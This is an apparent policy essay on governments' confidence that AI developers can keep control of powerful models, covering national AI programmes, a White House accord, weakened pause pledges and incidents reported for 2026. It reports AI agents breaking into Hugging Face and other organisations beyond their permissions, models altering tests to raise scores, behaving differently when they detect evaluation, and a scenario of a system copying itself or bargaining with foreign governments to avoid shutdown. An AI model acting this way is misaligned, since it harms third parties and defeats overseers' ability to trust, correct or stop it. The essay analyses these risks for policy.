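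As proof, Trump said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things (The Korea Times, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*, 2026). A president can make a company withdraw a model, as the June order against Fable 5 showed, but someone first has to tell him the model is dangerous. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab," and said he would support them if they chose to slow down. WYSO reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted companies to lead on safety because he thought hasty regulation would lose the race to China.

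Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials tend to dismiss the danger of losing control as science fiction because nobody has any experience of a superintelligent system.

Official strategies are less dismissive than Trump. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and it proposes research into understanding and controlling AI. But it treats unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to military use, and it singles out cyberattacks, weapons and foreign backdoors as the dangers to test for.

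Britain's 2021 National AI Strategy promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Matt Clifford's 2025 plan is mostly about growth and largely leaves such risks to the government's testing institute. China's 2017 national plan calls for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee went further and listed AI that tries to seize control from humans as a future risk.

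The European Union's code of practice for the largest models, published in 2025, lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must assess. The European Commission can also demand that a developer restrict or recall a model.

Several governments have acknowledged in writing that a developer could lose control of a powerful system. But the assumption that developers can keep control shows more strongly in their budgets, as India's tiny allocation for AI safety suggests.

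### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). The one-page accord is entirely voluntary, and the president described the approach as self-policing (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

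Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model during training and use, and that keep it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

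The accord's stated aim is for companies to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The signatories accept that it might make sense to make these steps law later. But the government does not appoint the auditors, and the companies have not agreed on a common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). None of the four layers requires a company to stop training or withhold a model if it cannot fix a problem.

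Three of the layers check the first one. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control, which acts beforehand or in real time to prevent a failure, from oversight, which mostly finds failures and corrects them afterwards. It argues that policy debates often confuse the two. An auditor can discover that a company's controls are weak, which is valuable if the company has been careless, but can only report the problem if nobody yet knows how to build strong enough controls.

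Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Nobody has built a system that researchers would call superintelligent, and the new usage obscures the difference between systems that developers have learned to manage and those they have not.

### Owning a system and controlling what it does

With most technologies, a state controls the machine by controlling the people who operate it. A tank, for example, stays in its shed until a crew drives it out. But an AI agent takes many steps that no person has chosen, so controlling the company does not guarantee control of the agent.

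*Control Inversion*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, divides "meaningful human control" into five abilities. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The table compares the five abilities with what a state gets by owning a model's weights and the building it runs in.

| Ability | What ownership provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
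| Understand the system | Access to every weight and every record of its activity | How it will behave in a new situation |
| Change its goals | The means to retrain it | Whether retraining changed the goal or only the behaviour that trainers saw |
| Limit its behaviour | The right to set rules and block access | Whether the limits cover every route to the same result |
| Overrule its decisions | The right to reverse any of them | Whether anyone notices in time |
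| Shut it down | The power switch | Whether copies are running elsewhere |

The second row is the hardest to grasp. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, developers score a model's actions and adjust its weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Suppose the score is the number of software tests a program passes. The model can raise it by repairing the program or by altering the tests. Even if trainers see only honest repairs, they cannot tell whether the model has learned to repair programs or to get a high score by whatever method is easiest. Rendall and colleagues stress that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, and that the difference may appear only afterwards.

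They also call it a fallacy that people could simply switch off a superintelligent system. Being switched off would stop such a system from reaching almost any goal, so it would have a reason to prevent a shutdown, perhaps by copying itself or by persuading its operators. They quote a scenario from the researcher Lukas Gloor in which a system might send its own code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. If a rival had accepted the offer, a state could not stop the system by shutting down its own data centres.

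Spending on sovereignty buys the middle column of the table. Nothing about ownership settles the right-hand one.

### The case for confidence

Governments have some good reasons to trust developers. By far the strongest is that AI systems mostly do what people ask. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. If one user in a million had caused a serious failure of control, there would have been 800 such failures every week, far more than have been publicly reported.

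Developers have also studied the risk themselves and judged it small. In a 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic concluded that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe by acting on its own was very low, though not quite negligible.

Training methods are improving as well. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues taught OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as lying or secretly sabotaging a task. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by one model, o3, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

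An AI system depends on its developer for chips and electricity, and governments have long experience of making companies manage dangerous technology. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence if, by hypothesis, we cannot conceive of it. A finance minister could fairly raise a similar problem, since the risks she budgets for have to be ones she can describe.

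Each of these arguments is weaker for the most powerful systems than for ordinary ones. Most of ChatGPT's record comes from short conversations in which a person reads every answer. Aguirre (2023) writes in *Keep the Future Human* that existing systems tend to be capable but narrow, general but in need of constant supervision, or autonomous but limited in scope. Their record is weak evidence about a system that is capable, general and autonomous at once.

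Tests may also make the models look better behaved than they are. Schoen and colleagues found that their trained models recognised more often that they were being tested, which explained part of the improvement. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier systems can now often tell a test from real use and sometimes behave differently in each. This also limits what an auditor under the White House Accord could establish.

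They reply to Fearon's question that people once found viruses hard to imagine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. This answers the suggestion that an unimaginable threat can be ignored, but it doesn't show that the threat is likely.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. In METR's view, they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test would score them. If so, this was the software-test problem on a much larger scale, and the agents attacked a real company without needing any hostility towards it or any wish for power.

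The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, announced it on 16 July. OpenAI took until 20 July to establish that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. The incident therefore only partly supports the claim that developers find and stop their failures, because OpenAI stopped the agents but Hugging Face noticed the attack first.

On 30 July Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April, according to Anadolu Agency. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident reports on Hugging Face, and another from Britain's AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward.

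In late September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its operators had authorised.

The tests worked, and OpenAI gave up a valuable product because of them, without any law requiring it to. But OpenAI has more money, chips and experience than almost any other developer, and it still could not make its newest model dependable by its own deadline. The Hugging Face agents and the shelved model also did things they had no permission to do, and a state would want a military system to stay within its permissions above all else.

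None of these incidents was a loss of control in the strongest sense, because people could still switch the systems off and did. But *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control comes in degrees, and that people can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence. By that measure, developers lost some control several times in 2026 and then recovered it. The assumption that they can always keep control is therefore already false. The weaker claim that they can regain it still stands, but it has been tested only on systems too weak to stop them.

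### A system strong enough to win with

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, accepts the premises of the case for racing and argues that whatever makes a race worth winning also makes it more dangerous to win. It does not estimate how likely loss of control is.

The argument starts from the racers' own premise that the first superintelligent system would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. A system able to defeat any army could also destroy its builder if the builder lost control of it. The premise also implies that loss of control is more likely, because a decisive lead requires very fast progress, perhaps with AI systems improving their own successors. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up or intervene. With very fast progress, methods of control that worked on one generation might fail on the next, and researchers would have little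 time to invent better ones.

Katzke and Futerman's first step is sound if the system acts on its own. A nuclear arsenal could also destroy its owner, but it doesn't choose targets. They argue that military advantage would come largely from autonomous action, so a state would build systems that pursue goals with little supervision. This is plausible but not certain, because a state might gain a great deal from narrower tools that people operate, such as software that tracks submarines, with much less risk of losing control.

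The premise about military advantage is also open to doubt. Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent. Advocates of racing could use this argument to play down the danger of an uncontrolled system, but it would also weaken the reason for racing.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from decisive advantage to sudden progress. A country that already has most of the world's AI compute, as the United States does, could pull ahead over several years while export controls held its rivals back. Katzke and Futerman think this route is less likely because rivals would see defeat coming and could spy or attack, and because the technology would spread. But spying takes time to produce results, and a nuclear-armed country is dangerous to attack. If the lead grew more slowly, the leading country would have more time to develop controls, provided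 it used the time for that.

A worked example in the paper shows how much a government's decision to build a powerful system depends on its confidence that it can control it. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers equally disastrous whether or not China keeps control. Given these estimates, the United States would choose to build its own system.

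That decision depends on the 10 per cent estimate. If the true figure is 30 per cent, building is the more dangerous choice, but a government that takes control for granted will put the figure at zero and miss the danger. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese system from 20 to 5 per cent, the United States would be safer holding back even if the 10 per cent estimate were right. The example also leaves out the risk of provoking a war. If building carries a separate 15 per cent risk of war, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent. The total risk of building is then 23.5 per cent, which is higher than the 20 per cent risk of holding back.

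The argument applies only to states that want a decisive advantage, so it gives Singapore no reason to worry about a model for Southeast Asian languages.

### Would a superintelligent system hold the power itself?

Aguirre goes further in *Control Inversion*, arguing that people could not control a superintelligent system for long and that it would therefore absorb the power its builders expected to gain. He gives three reasons.

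His first reason is that people would lose a contest for control with a system that is faster and better at strategy, whatever restrictions they first placed on it. This assumes that the system's goals conflict with theirs, and there would be no contest if developers could give it the right goals. Rendall and colleagues explain why a conflict is likely unless someone prevents it: money, computing power and survival help with almost any goal, so a system with slightly wrong goals would still have reason to seek them. But Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, thinks more work is needed to show that AI is likely to disempower people radically.

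Aguirre's second reason applies even to a system with good goals. He imagines a chief executive who experiences one day while his company experiences fifty. By the time he has read a report, it is long out of date, and he either approves what he cannot follow or holds everything up. He keeps his title and legal powers, but they give him less and less control.

Leaders already direct organisations they cannot follow in detail, but their methods may not work on a superintelligent system. A president cannot read everything two million civil servants write, so he sets limits, hires inspectors and dismisses people who break the rules. Those inspectors think at the same speed as the people they inspect. A superintelligent system would need AI inspectors to keep pace with it, and someone would then have to trust the inspectors. The July incident makes that trust harder to justify, since hundreds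 of agents that should have been working separately joined the same attack.

Aguirre's third reason is that competition and the savings from delegation push AI companies to hand decisions to their systems before they have good controls. This reason concerns how people behave, which governments could change.

He concedes that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers used formally verified systems, meaning software with mathematical proofs that it meets its specification, and expanded their abilities slowly. That would reverse most current priorities. He therefore makes a strong case that nobody is on course to achieve control, but he does not prove that control is impossible. A state that hopes to use a superintelligent system as a weapon would need to say which part of his case is wrong.

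### What experts think

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which about 100 experts prepared with the backing of some 30 countries, judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. It also found that they were improving in relevant abilities, such as working autonomously, and that experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. The attack on Hugging Face five months later makes that improvement a more pressing concern, though it gives no reason to reverse the report's judgement about existing systems.

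In the largest survey, from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some were asked how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 10 per cent. Rendall and colleagues add that 40 per cent of the researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

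These numbers are opinions about something nobody has observed. The median answer to a differently worded question about extinction in the same survey was 5 per cent, and only about one in seven of those invited took part. Building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. But the answers show far less confidence than Trump's posts. American regulators aim for a risk of serious core damage below one in 10,000 a year for each nuclear reactor. By that standard, a technology whose own researchers put the risk at even roughly one in ten would not get a licence.

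Even a government that doubts the 10 per cent figure needs evidence that the risk is low before it can rely on developers to keep a powerful system under control, and the experts' disagreement means that it has none.

### Does a smaller national developer have more reason for confidence?

A newer developer's best protection is that its models are weaker. The models in South Korea's contest or Singapore's SEA-LION family cannot do what OpenAI's agents did in July, and a team with 1,000 processors cannot run nearly as many agents. A newer developer can also learn from published reports of other developers' accidents before its own models can cause similar ones.

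This protection is temporary. If a national programme succeeds but stays about a year behind the frontier, its models will match OpenAI's July agents in the summer of 2027. By then the leading companies will have had a year's practice with such systems, while the national developer will be handling them for the first time, with fewer people to monitor them. Its test setups will also be new and may be badly configured, which is how the Anthropic incidents began.

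A team that adapts a foreign open-weight model may also inherit hidden behaviour, while a team that trains a model from scratch has to do all the testing itself.

Developers' attitudes to safety also vary. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, and several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects never came close to building the most advanced systems, and the count predates ChatGPT. But a ministry choosing a national champion will usually ask about performance, cost and patriotism before it asks about safety.

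A smaller developer has more reason to be confident that it can control its current model than the one it has promised to build.

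## Does the competition make AI less safe?

A developer that doubts it can control its next model could build it more slowly, but a less careful rival might then overtake it. Competition can also lead governments to relax safety laws, regulate companies they have a stake in, and pay for more developers of potentially dangerous models. There is good evidence that competition has weakened companies' safety promises. Nobody has shown that competition caused a particular accident, which would require knowing what the developer would have done without rivals.

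### Weaker promises from companies

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. The company would pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise. Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

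Anthropic blamed competition for narrowing its safety pledge. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told Time that it made no sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

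Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic complained that governments had turned from safety to competitiveness. It also doubted that one company could build the strongest safeguards alone, and cited a RAND report which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

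In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says that blaming competitive pressure omits a lot but "doesn't seem wrong". That seems fair. Better tests would have removed one of Anthropic's reasons, but a company that promised to stop alone would still have feared being overtaken.

Anthropic has replaced its promise to stop with published safety goals, which are nonbinding and which it grades itself on. It also publishes risk reports every three to six months, and outside experts must review them in some circumstances. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the dangers of its models, but they can no longer hold the company to that promise.

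The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their promises to pause as well. OpenAI's policy lets it change its requirements depending on what competitors do. Companies that will pause only if the others do are in a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate but anyone who cooperates alone loses out.

Rivalry between companies explains these changes better than rivalry between states. Anthropic's closest competitors were American, and Anthropic did not mention China in its announcement. Governments contributed by not imposing the same rule on every developer. The effect on safety is less clear, because nobody has identified a model that Anthropic's old policy would have stopped and the new one allowed. Six weeks after dropping the promise, the company still kept Mythos Preview off the market because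 of its hacking ability.

### Later rules in Europe, fewer in the United States

The EU's AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI built into products a year later. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*.

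Some governments that want sovereign AI cited the race as a reason for the delay. At a summit on digital sovereignty they held in Berlin in November 2025, France and Germany called for a 12-month postponement, Space Daily reports. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said that uncertainty about the law was slowing innovation while the United States and China led the AI race, according to Euronews (2025). When EU governments gave their final approval in June 2026, the Cypriot deputy minister Marilena Raouna welcomed a step towards "a more competitive European Union", according to Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules*.

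The European Commission's stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were not ready. The delay was also part of a much wider programme to simplify EU laws. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists ten simplification packages since February 2025, covering areas that include farming, chemicals, cars and food safety. Since an AI race cannot explain simpler rules for chemicals, European politics, and above all business complaints about regulation, explain the delay better. Talk of a race probably made it easier to defend.

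The delay matters most to job and loan applicants, because a badly tested system might wrongly reject them. It has little effect on the risk of losing control of AI, because the separate duties for developers of the largest general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked an executive order by President Biden that had required developers of frontier models to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share their safety test results. Trump's replacement order made it American policy to sustain the country's global dominance in AI. In late September 2026, after some AI industry leaders had asked for a slower pace, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

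Competition with China is a more prominent reason for loosening AI rules in the United States than in Europe, but domestic politics still explains a good deal. Trump has cut regulation in many industries where China is no threat, and AI companies lobbied for lighter rules. Despite the China argument, 99 senators voted to let states regulate AI, and the governors of New York and California signed laws on frontier models. Fear of foreign rivals can also make a government stricter, and may have done so when Washington ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from Fable 5. The evidence that competition between countries has weakened safety law is therefore moderate at best. Officials clearly use the China argument, but they might have made many of the same decisions without it.

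### When a regulator is also an investor or customer

A government that pays for a national champion usually has to regulate it too. Canada plans to invest in Cohere, is already exploring where its departments could use the company's models, and makes the laws the company must obey. Suppose Canada's safety institute found a serious flaw in a new model and the resulting delay cut Cohere's value by a tenth. The government's C$1.6 billion stake would lose C$160 million on paper, more than three times what it plans to invest in the institute. Cohere might also miss the jobs and revenue targets that the minister had promised voters.

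In South Korea, the science ministry runs the contest for a national model and also enforces the AI Basic Act, so it would embarrass itself if it had to punish a company it had just chosen as a winner. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won (about $22,000), and the ministry has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. The delay doesn't prove favouritism, because governments often give companies time to adapt to a new law.

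Governments have faced such a conflict before, with nuclear power. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974, after critics said the commission put promotion first. Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, a parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company that ran the plant.

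The closest case in AI is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The government was a customer that wanted fewer limits, and it also used its authority to declare the company a supply-chain risk. Other developers could conclude that they may lose far more than one contract if they keep a safety limit. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. They did so partly for the money, and most of the change came before the dispute.

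Competition between states best explains these conflicts of interest, since it is why governments buy stakes in AI companies and want their models for the armed forces. But there is little evidence of harm. No government is publicly known to have hidden or softened a safety test to protect a company it backs, and the Canadian investment is too recent to have produced such a case.

### More developers with weights to protect

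Each country that trains its own powerful model adds another set of weights that spies or criminals could steal. If each of n developers has the same chance p of losing its weights in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent with five developers and 26 per cent with fifteen. If the ten extra developers are less experienced and p is 5 per cent for each of them, the chance with fifteen rises to 46 per cent. These numbers are invented. Companies disclose so little about how they protect their weights that the Future of Life Institute does not try to grade it.

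A theft does much more damage if the stolen model is better than what anyone can download. In August 2026 the best Korean model had already been published by its developer, and several Chinese open-weight models scored higher, so a thief would have gained little from stealing it. For the same reason, another middling open model adds little danger. The worrying releases make a dangerous new ability freely available, and by 2026 those came mostly from China.

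Developers cannot recall a published model, and users can remove its safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

Some published models have weak safeguards to begin with. In September 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, reported on three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of them complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, while the American models tested complied with 8 per cent. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow an attacker's harmful instructions.

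CAISI has a conflict of interest, because it belongs to a department that promotes American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used its results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The gap it found is too large to dismiss for that reason. But the models it tested are now old, and a company using an open model can add its own filters.

There are more developers because governments want independence, but most open releases come from rivalry between companies. A company that is behind can win users by giving away what the leader sells. Governments also encourage open releases. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 supported open models partly because other countries might otherwise build on Chinese ones. An open release can't be undone, and users can strip out the model's safeguards. It is much less clear how much harm this has caused, because the most dangerous abilities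 appeared first in models whose developers kept the weights private.

### Do developers with state support take less care?

The 2024 Seoul commitments allow a rough comparison. Sixteen companies and institutes signed them at that year's AI summit, according to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Each agreed to publish a policy setting out which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. The details were due before a summit in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

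METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 20 signatories, including some that joined later. By December 2025, 12 of them had published a policy and six had published nothing. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's policy covered AI that runs on devices.

The table compares three leading developers with five that governments own, fund or favour. All eight signed the Seoul commitments. The index is from the Future of Life Institute and uses the American grading scale from 0 to 4.3. The information on who signed the EU's code of practice comes from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

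| Developer | Published a safety policy | Signed the EU code | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.01 |
| Zhipu, China | No | No | 0.88 |
| Mistral, France | No | Yes | 0.33 |
| Cohere, Canada | Yes | Yes | Not graded |
| Naver, South Korea | Yes | No | Not graded |
| G42, UAE | Yes | No | Not graded |

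Three of the five state-favoured developers kept their promise to publish. Zhipu and Mistral had not done so by the index's evidence cutoff in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline. Zhipu is the most worrying case, because its models are much stronger than Cohere's and it publishes their weights.

A company can publish a safety policy that falls far short of good practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 published policies and found a median of about 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practices of all the others would still score only 54 per cent. Many of the commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

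A company can also sign the EU code without committing to its safety chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models. *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the company planned to endorse the other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, because it had stopped trying to build such models. Naver, G42 and Zhipu may have had little reason to sign if they sell few models in Europe.

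Mistral, which came last in the index, told AFP that the grading method did not suit its approach to building models, most of which it publishes, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Three Chinese developers of open models scored higher, so openness alone does not explain Mistral's result. Mistral lost marks partly because it discloses little about its work. It didn't answer the institute's survey, and Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives it 0 for explaining how it acquires training data. In August, too late to count toward the index, Mistral released an open model that checks whether other models' answers break a developer's rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026).

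The index has weaknesses. Seven experts graded mostly public information, so a careful but secretive company would do badly. The institute that runs the index campaigns for stricter control of AI. The experts also gave their grades before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, an attack that might have lowered OpenAI's score.

Company leaders' attitudes do not neatly match the ranking either. Zhipu's chief executive signed a public statement supporting a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe, but no leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind did.

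State support is probably not the main reason for the low scores. Elon Musk's xAI, which has far more money than Mistral and did not need a government to create it, scored only 0.65. Smaller developers have fewer people to run tests and write reports, and those with weaker models have had less need to. State support may do more harm by shielding a company from pressure to improve. France defended Mistral against binding rules in 2023, and neither France nor the EU has made the company publish the policy it promised in Seoul.

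### The pauses of 2026

Competition does not always prevent leading developers from pausing work while their rivals carry on, as two of them paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its newest models' reinforcement learning for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

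In late September, after more trouble with its agents, OpenAI also paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

These decisions show that companies will give up some speed for safety. However, they came after public accidents, when carrying on could have led to lawsuits, new laws or another break-in. A short pause also sets a company back very little. If the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, it grows by only about 6 per cent in two weeks, but a company that stopped for a year would be a factor of five behind. We cannot tell from the August pauses whether any company would accept that.

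Developers also asked for a general slowdown. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. According to ANI, Sam Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Staff of rival companies signed an appeal called *Pacing the Frontier*. Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

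The Future of Life Institute had already noted in July that the leading companies would support a pause only if developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and under terms that others could verify. Nobody had offered to go first or said who would decide when to start. A slowdown could also benefit the companies that asked for it by protecting them from newcomers. But if they are sincere, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to slow down as long as the others do, and inspections might be enough to secure a slowdown.

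Competition can also spread good practice. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of its first, and that laws in California, New York and the EU now require something like them. Anthropic had hoped for such a "race to the top". It is hard to know how much credit the company deserves, because governments were pressing for these policies at the same time.

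### Could national models make AI safer?

Supporters of national AI can argue that a government needs people who have built a large model in order to regulate one well. Someone who has trained a model knows which problems a developer can hide and which records to ask for, such as those that cleared Upstage of copying. A ministry can require these records from developers it funds, whereas a foreign company can refuse to provide them.

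Independent testing also depends on access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute relies on the consent of American developers, whereas a national developer would be subject to national law. But Britain built one of the best-known testing bodies without a frontier developer of its own, so expertise does not require a national model. Testing a much weaker domestic model also may not prepare officials for the most dangerous systems.

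Publicly funded models can help researchers too. Switzerland's Apertus project has published its training code, intermediate versions of its model and the final weights. Outside scientists can therefore study how a behaviour develops during training, which they usually cannot do with a commercial model.

The most ambitious argument is that if one company or government alone controlled a far stronger AI than anyone else, it could use it to dominate others. More developers would make that harder, but each would also be another possible source of accidents. Suppose each developer of such a system has a 1 per cent chance of accidentally causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that the chance of someone abusing the power is 20 per cent divided by the number of developers, because they keep one another in check.

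| Number of developers | Accident | Abuse of power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 21% |
| 5 | 5% | 4% | 9% |
| 20 | 18% | 1% | 19% |

On these invented figures, about five developers would be safest. If each had a 5 per cent chance of an accident instead, the safest number would be two. So people who fear tyranny more than accidents will want more countries to have powerful AI than people who fear accidents more, even if they agree about everything else.

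This argument works only for countries that could build a system strong enough to restrain the leader. A Canadian or Korean model that trails by a year would hardly stop a superpower from abusing a superintelligent system.

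## Could governments get the same security without a separate national model?

Most governments could get much of the security they want without training their own model. A ministry could run a good open-weight model on its own machines and buy better services from abroad while they are available. It would then keep working after a cutoff, at a fraction of the cost of training a model, but it would lack the newest capabilities if a supplier withheld them. Governments could try to solve that problem through joint development, bargaining or treaties.

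| Alternative | Cost to the state | Capability | Protection against a cutoff | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured access agreement | Low, unless it offers data centres in return | The best models on sale | Weak against a foreign government's order | Adds no new developer |
| Open-weight model hosted at home | Chips and staff to run it | Some months behind | Strong for the copy it holds, weak for later versions | The host must test a model it did not train |
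| Joint development | Perhaps $500 billion for a frontier model | At the frontier, if it succeeds | Strong after training, but it needs imported chips | One more frontier developer, in place of several small ones |
| Bargaining through supplies | Little money, but a risk of retaliation | Whatever it can bargain for | Depends on whether the threat is believable | Little direct effect |
| Limits on frontier development | Inspections and lost benefits | Held down for everyone | No promise of access, but a smaller gap | Potentially the largest gain, if states can verify it |

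### Contracts that promise access

The cheapest protection is a better contract. Ballesteros, of the Oxford Internet Institute, and her co-author Nicklas Berild Lundblad suggest that contracts for critical technology should guarantee continued access, let the customer move to another supplier, provide fallback access to essential assets and impose real penalties for interruptions. But they accept that customers have much less influence when a government acts on security grounds. A penalty clause would not have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026, and the ability to switch supplier quickly would have been more useful.

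Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wants to give American developers a reason to oppose such orders. In an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, he proposed that countries help developers build large data centres within about two years, in return for guaranteed access to frontier models on the same terms as the American market. A developer with a gigawatt of computing in Australia would then have something to lose if Washington cut Australia off. Leicht would rather countries made these deals with companies than with the US government, because the government can reopen its agreements over unrelated disputes. He says Washington brought food standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain.

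A guarantee of access on the same terms as Americans gives no protection when Americans lose access too, and Leicht concedes that the June order would not have breached such a deal. Access to restricted models like Mythos would require a further agreement on security standards, including limits on firms' ties to China. When he gave the interview, Leicht knew of no data-centre deal that included the guarantee.

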